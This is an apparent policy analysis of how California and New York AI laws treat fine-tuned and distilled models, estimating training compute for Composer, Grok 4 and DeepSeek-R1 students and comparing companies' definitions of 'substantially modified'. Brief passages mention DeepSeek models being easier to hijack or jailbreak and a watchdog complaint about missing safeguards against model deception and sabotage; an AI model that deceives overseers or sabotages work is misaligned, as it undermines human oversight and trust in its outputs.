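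Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights, but Cursor trained it for longer. Cursor says that 85 percent of the compute budget went to its own additional training, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. If the other 15 percent is Synopticon's 8.8 × 10^24, the total is 5.9 × 10^25. A social media post by elie (2026), *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute*, equates the budget with training 200 billion active weights on 56 trillion tokens, which works out to 6.7 × 10^25. The two estimates may share some assumptions, so their agreement is only modest support.

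Both totals are below 10^26. Even if they were above it, Cursor could argue that Composer is not a foundation model, because SB 53 defines foundation models as general-purpose and Cursor designed Composer for software engineering. That argument would be hard to make, because Kimi K2.5 is a general-purpose model and the further training that produced Composer did not necessarily remove Kimi's other abilities.

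The exemption will not cover Cursor's next model. Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, that is about 6 × 10^26 operations. By August 2026, Cursor had announced on its website that it had become Grok Build. If Cursor and the maker of Grok are now affiliates, SB 53 combines their revenues to determine whether either is a large developer.

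### DeepSeek-R1's distilled versions

DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 along with six smaller models distilled from it. DeepSeek made the smaller models by fine-tuning open-weight Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. The largest started from a 70-billion-weight Llama model, which Meta had trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations for Meta's training.

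If every example was 32,000 tokens long and DeepSeek trained on each one three times, its share would be 3.2 × 10^22 operations, or $32,000. That is an upper limit, and the true figure is probably several times lower. The teacher model, R1, was also well below the legal thresholds. Training its base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations (37 billion weights per token and 14.8 trillion tokens), and the reinforcement learning that followed added comparatively little.

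### The results

The figures used for each model are as follows.

| Model | Original compute | Added compute | Who did the training | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | About 2.5 × 10^26 | About 2.5 × 10^26 | xAI did both | Fair for the total, low for the split |
| Composer 2 | About 8.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 to 3.5 × 10^25 | Moonshot, then Cursor | Fair for the ratio, low for the totals |
| Composer 2.5 | 0.9 to 1.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 to 5.7 × 10^25 | Moonshot, then Cursor | Fair for the ratio, low for the totals |
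| R1's 70-billion-weight student | 6.3 × 10^24 | Under 3.2 × 10^22 | Meta, then DeepSeek | High that it is far below every threshold |

The next table applies the tests as if each had been in force when the company released the model.

| Model | SB 1047's 25 percent test | SB 1047's final test | RAISE Act as signed | Wording now shared by California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | New covered model, xAI responsible | Covered, xAI responsible | Frontier model, xAI responsible | Frontier model on both readings, xAI responsible |
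| Composer 2 | Not a derivative, but too small to be covered | Not covered | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model on either reading |
| Composer 2.5 | Not a derivative, but too small to be covered | Not covered | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model on either reading |
| R1's 70-billion-weight student | Derivative of a model too small to be covered | Not covered | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model on either reading |

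Composer 2 received three or four times as much training from Cursor as from Moonshot, so it would clearly have stopped being a derivative under the 25 percent test. This would have made no practical difference, because neither company trained a covered model. Cursor's training compute was close to the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations in SB 1047's final text, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model.

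The results would have been very different if Kimi K2.5 had taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and Cursor's spending had stayed the same. Cursor would have used 22 percent of the original compute if it spent $26 million and 29 percent if it spent $35 million. The lower amount also corresponds to fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations, and the higher amount to more. Under either version of SB 1047, responsibility for a widely used product could therefore have depended on what Sanger meant by "4×".

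In the same hypothetical case, Cursor would be a frontier developer under the reading of SB 53 that counts Moonshot's training, but not under the reading that counts only Cursor's own. It would not have been a large developer under the signed RAISE Act, because it would have spent far less than $100 million on frontier models.

R1's students fall outside New York's original distillation clause because their teacher was too small. Even with a teacher the size of Grok 4, they would have needed more than 150 times as much training to reach the clause's $5 million minimum. In its safety framework, xAI cites R1 as evidence that training on another model's reasoning can quickly reproduce advanced capabilities with far less compute, and says it has security measures against such large-scale copying.

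A model below the threshold can still be risky. The Carnegie Endowment notes that SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, even though US government testers found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day need further legislation.

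### Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

None of the largest AI companies appears to have published how much of its training compute went to reinforcement learning in 2026. Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that major gains in ability were coming from scaling up reinforcement learning, but they gave no percentage in the article's public introduction. Epoch AI has called the data on how reinforcement learning scales "thin".

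Cursor's ratios are the best recent figures. Cursor's own training made up 75 to 80 percent of Composer 2's compute and 85 percent of Composer 2.5's, although both shares include continued pre-training. The final post-training stage of EngGPT2 took 0.6 percent of its compute. The xAI chart from mid-2025 shows a share of about half. These companies differ too much in size and purpose to calculate an industry average from their figures.

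Cursor's figures show why a compute test has to count later training. A rule limited to pre-training would have measured only a small part of the compute used to build Composer 2.5. The figures also show that SB 53's ambiguity matters less as the modifier's share of the compute grows. Cursor would have needed another 3.3 to 4.1 × 10^25 operations to take Composer 2.5 over the threshold on a cumulative count, or 4.3 to 5.0 × 10^25 if only its own compute counted. The difference is Moonshot's contribution, worth about $10 million of computing.

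The computing used in reinforcement learning is harder to count than the computing used in pre-training because the model has to generate its own training material. Fireworks AI, a separate company, ran the computers that generated Composer 2's attempts at each programming problem.

Training on a token usually takes about six operations per weight, and generating it adds about two. A developer that left out generation would therefore report about a quarter less compute for reinforcement learning than it used, or even less if it discarded many attempts without training on them. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 2.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, including generation. Its total is 1.05 × 10^26, which is above SB 53's threshold of 10^26. Without generation, the total would be about 9.9 × 10^25, just below the threshold.

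SB 53 counts the computing power used for reinforcement learning. Generating attempts is an essential part of that process, so the better reading is that the count includes the computing power used to generate them, even if a supplier ran some of the machines on the developer's behalf. But neither state has issued detailed instructions on how to count, and a company just below the threshold has an obvious reason to leave that computing power out.

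The cost per operation also differs between pre-training and reinforcement learning. In its training cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their top speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, an operation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning, and 10^26 reinforcement learning operations would cost about $450 million on chips with the H100's top speed, rented for $2 an hour each.

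If Cursor's "85 percent of the compute budget" refers to chip time and all the added training was reinforcement learning, Cursor's share of the operations would be about 74 percent. Cursor's newer chips and less precise arithmetic also complicate the estimate. Cursor did part of Composer 2's training with 4-bit numbers, which a chip can process much faster than the 16-bit numbers in Epoch AI's calculation. A test that counts operations treats both kinds the same.

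At $450 million per 10^26 operations, reaching SB 1047's compute threshold for fine-tuning would have cost $135 million, so the bill's $10 million minimum cost would have been even less likely to exempt anyone.

More training compute does not always produce a better model. GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A developer that improves a model more efficiently could release a stronger successor that falls below a compute threshold the older model passed.

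### How companies define a substantially modified model

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, the part of SB 53 on frameworks and reports, leaves each large developer to define "substantially modified". Google's definition is the clearest among the frameworks compared here.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, sets two conditions for treating a later version as a substantial modification that needs a further full assessment:

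1. the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better;
2. Google believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

Google checks for such changes after a round of post-training. It looks at the model's origin, size and general test scores, and may run short versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. It compares each version with the last one that received a full assessment, so small updates cannot add up unnoticed.

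The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was broader, calling for a further assessment whenever a later version of a model met the first condition. Under the current text, Google can release a noticeably stronger model without a new full assessment if it believes the original safety case still holds. This saves work on models far below a dangerous level, but it relies on Google's own judgement. In Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomed the clearer process for reassessing new versions but criticised the limited role of outsiders.

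Google's definition would also not cover an update that only weakened a model's refusals, because both of its conditions depend on an increase in capability.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May 2026 and used for SB 53, does not define the phrase. Its closest passage concerns models subject to the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI promises to update its report on such a model if it has reason to think the basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, for example because further post-training has changed the model's capabilities. Every six months, OpenAI also considers whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it may skip an update if it plans to release a stronger model within a month.

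That process does not fully answer the question under California's SB 53, because the law's report is due by the time the model is released and a six-monthly review could come well after that. OpenAI also says it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, but it does not say what result would make the changes substantial.

xAI's December 2025 framework contains no test for substantial modification either. In the version effective from June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) lists the release of an updated model among the events that may lead to smaller evaluations, which would help it decide whether to update its report. The wording closely resembles OpenAI's and leaves the company similar freedom.

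Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. In its announcement of the framework, Anthropic does not explain how it identifies a substantial modification, but it recommends a federal law under which developers would update a model's system card (a long published report on its tests and risks) when they substantially modify the model.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

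### Reports on updated versions

Large developers have published safety documents for at least some updated models, whether or not their frameworks define the legal trigger. Google issued a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' policies. The card refers readers to the earlier Gemini 3 Pro card for usage rules. By August, Google's list of recent cards included cards for other small version updates, such as Gemini 3.6 Flash. OpenAI released a safety report with GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

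OpenAI was less forthcoming before SB 53. In 2025 it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini performed better on many tests (Fortune, 2025). That argument would not be enough under SB 53, where whether a model counts as a frontier model depends on the number of operations used to train it, even if the company already sells a stronger one.

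Developers also revise reports after publishing them. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) recorded changes to 251 sentences on July 14. Many of the changes only corrected spacing, punctuation or page numbers, but Anthropic also added a changelog. Such a dated record helps outsiders tell whether a company has changed the model or only its description.

No public complaint or enforcement action appears to have depended on whether a developer had substantially modified a model. In the closest case, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high, and the group read the framework as requiring protections against deception and sabotage at that risk level.

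OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but accepted that its wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). The company had tried to clarify in the safety report released with the model that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred together with an ability to act autonomously over long periods. The Midas Project responded that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law, but did not say whether it would investigate.

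The complaint concerned safeguards, but a dispute over a modified model could easily proceed the same way. A watchdog would point to a large improvement and a missing report, and the company would reply that it did not consider the changes substantial. If the company were Google, the Attorney General could test that answer against its published conditions. Under OpenAI's framework, the two sides would argue mainly about the ordinary meaning of "substantially modified".
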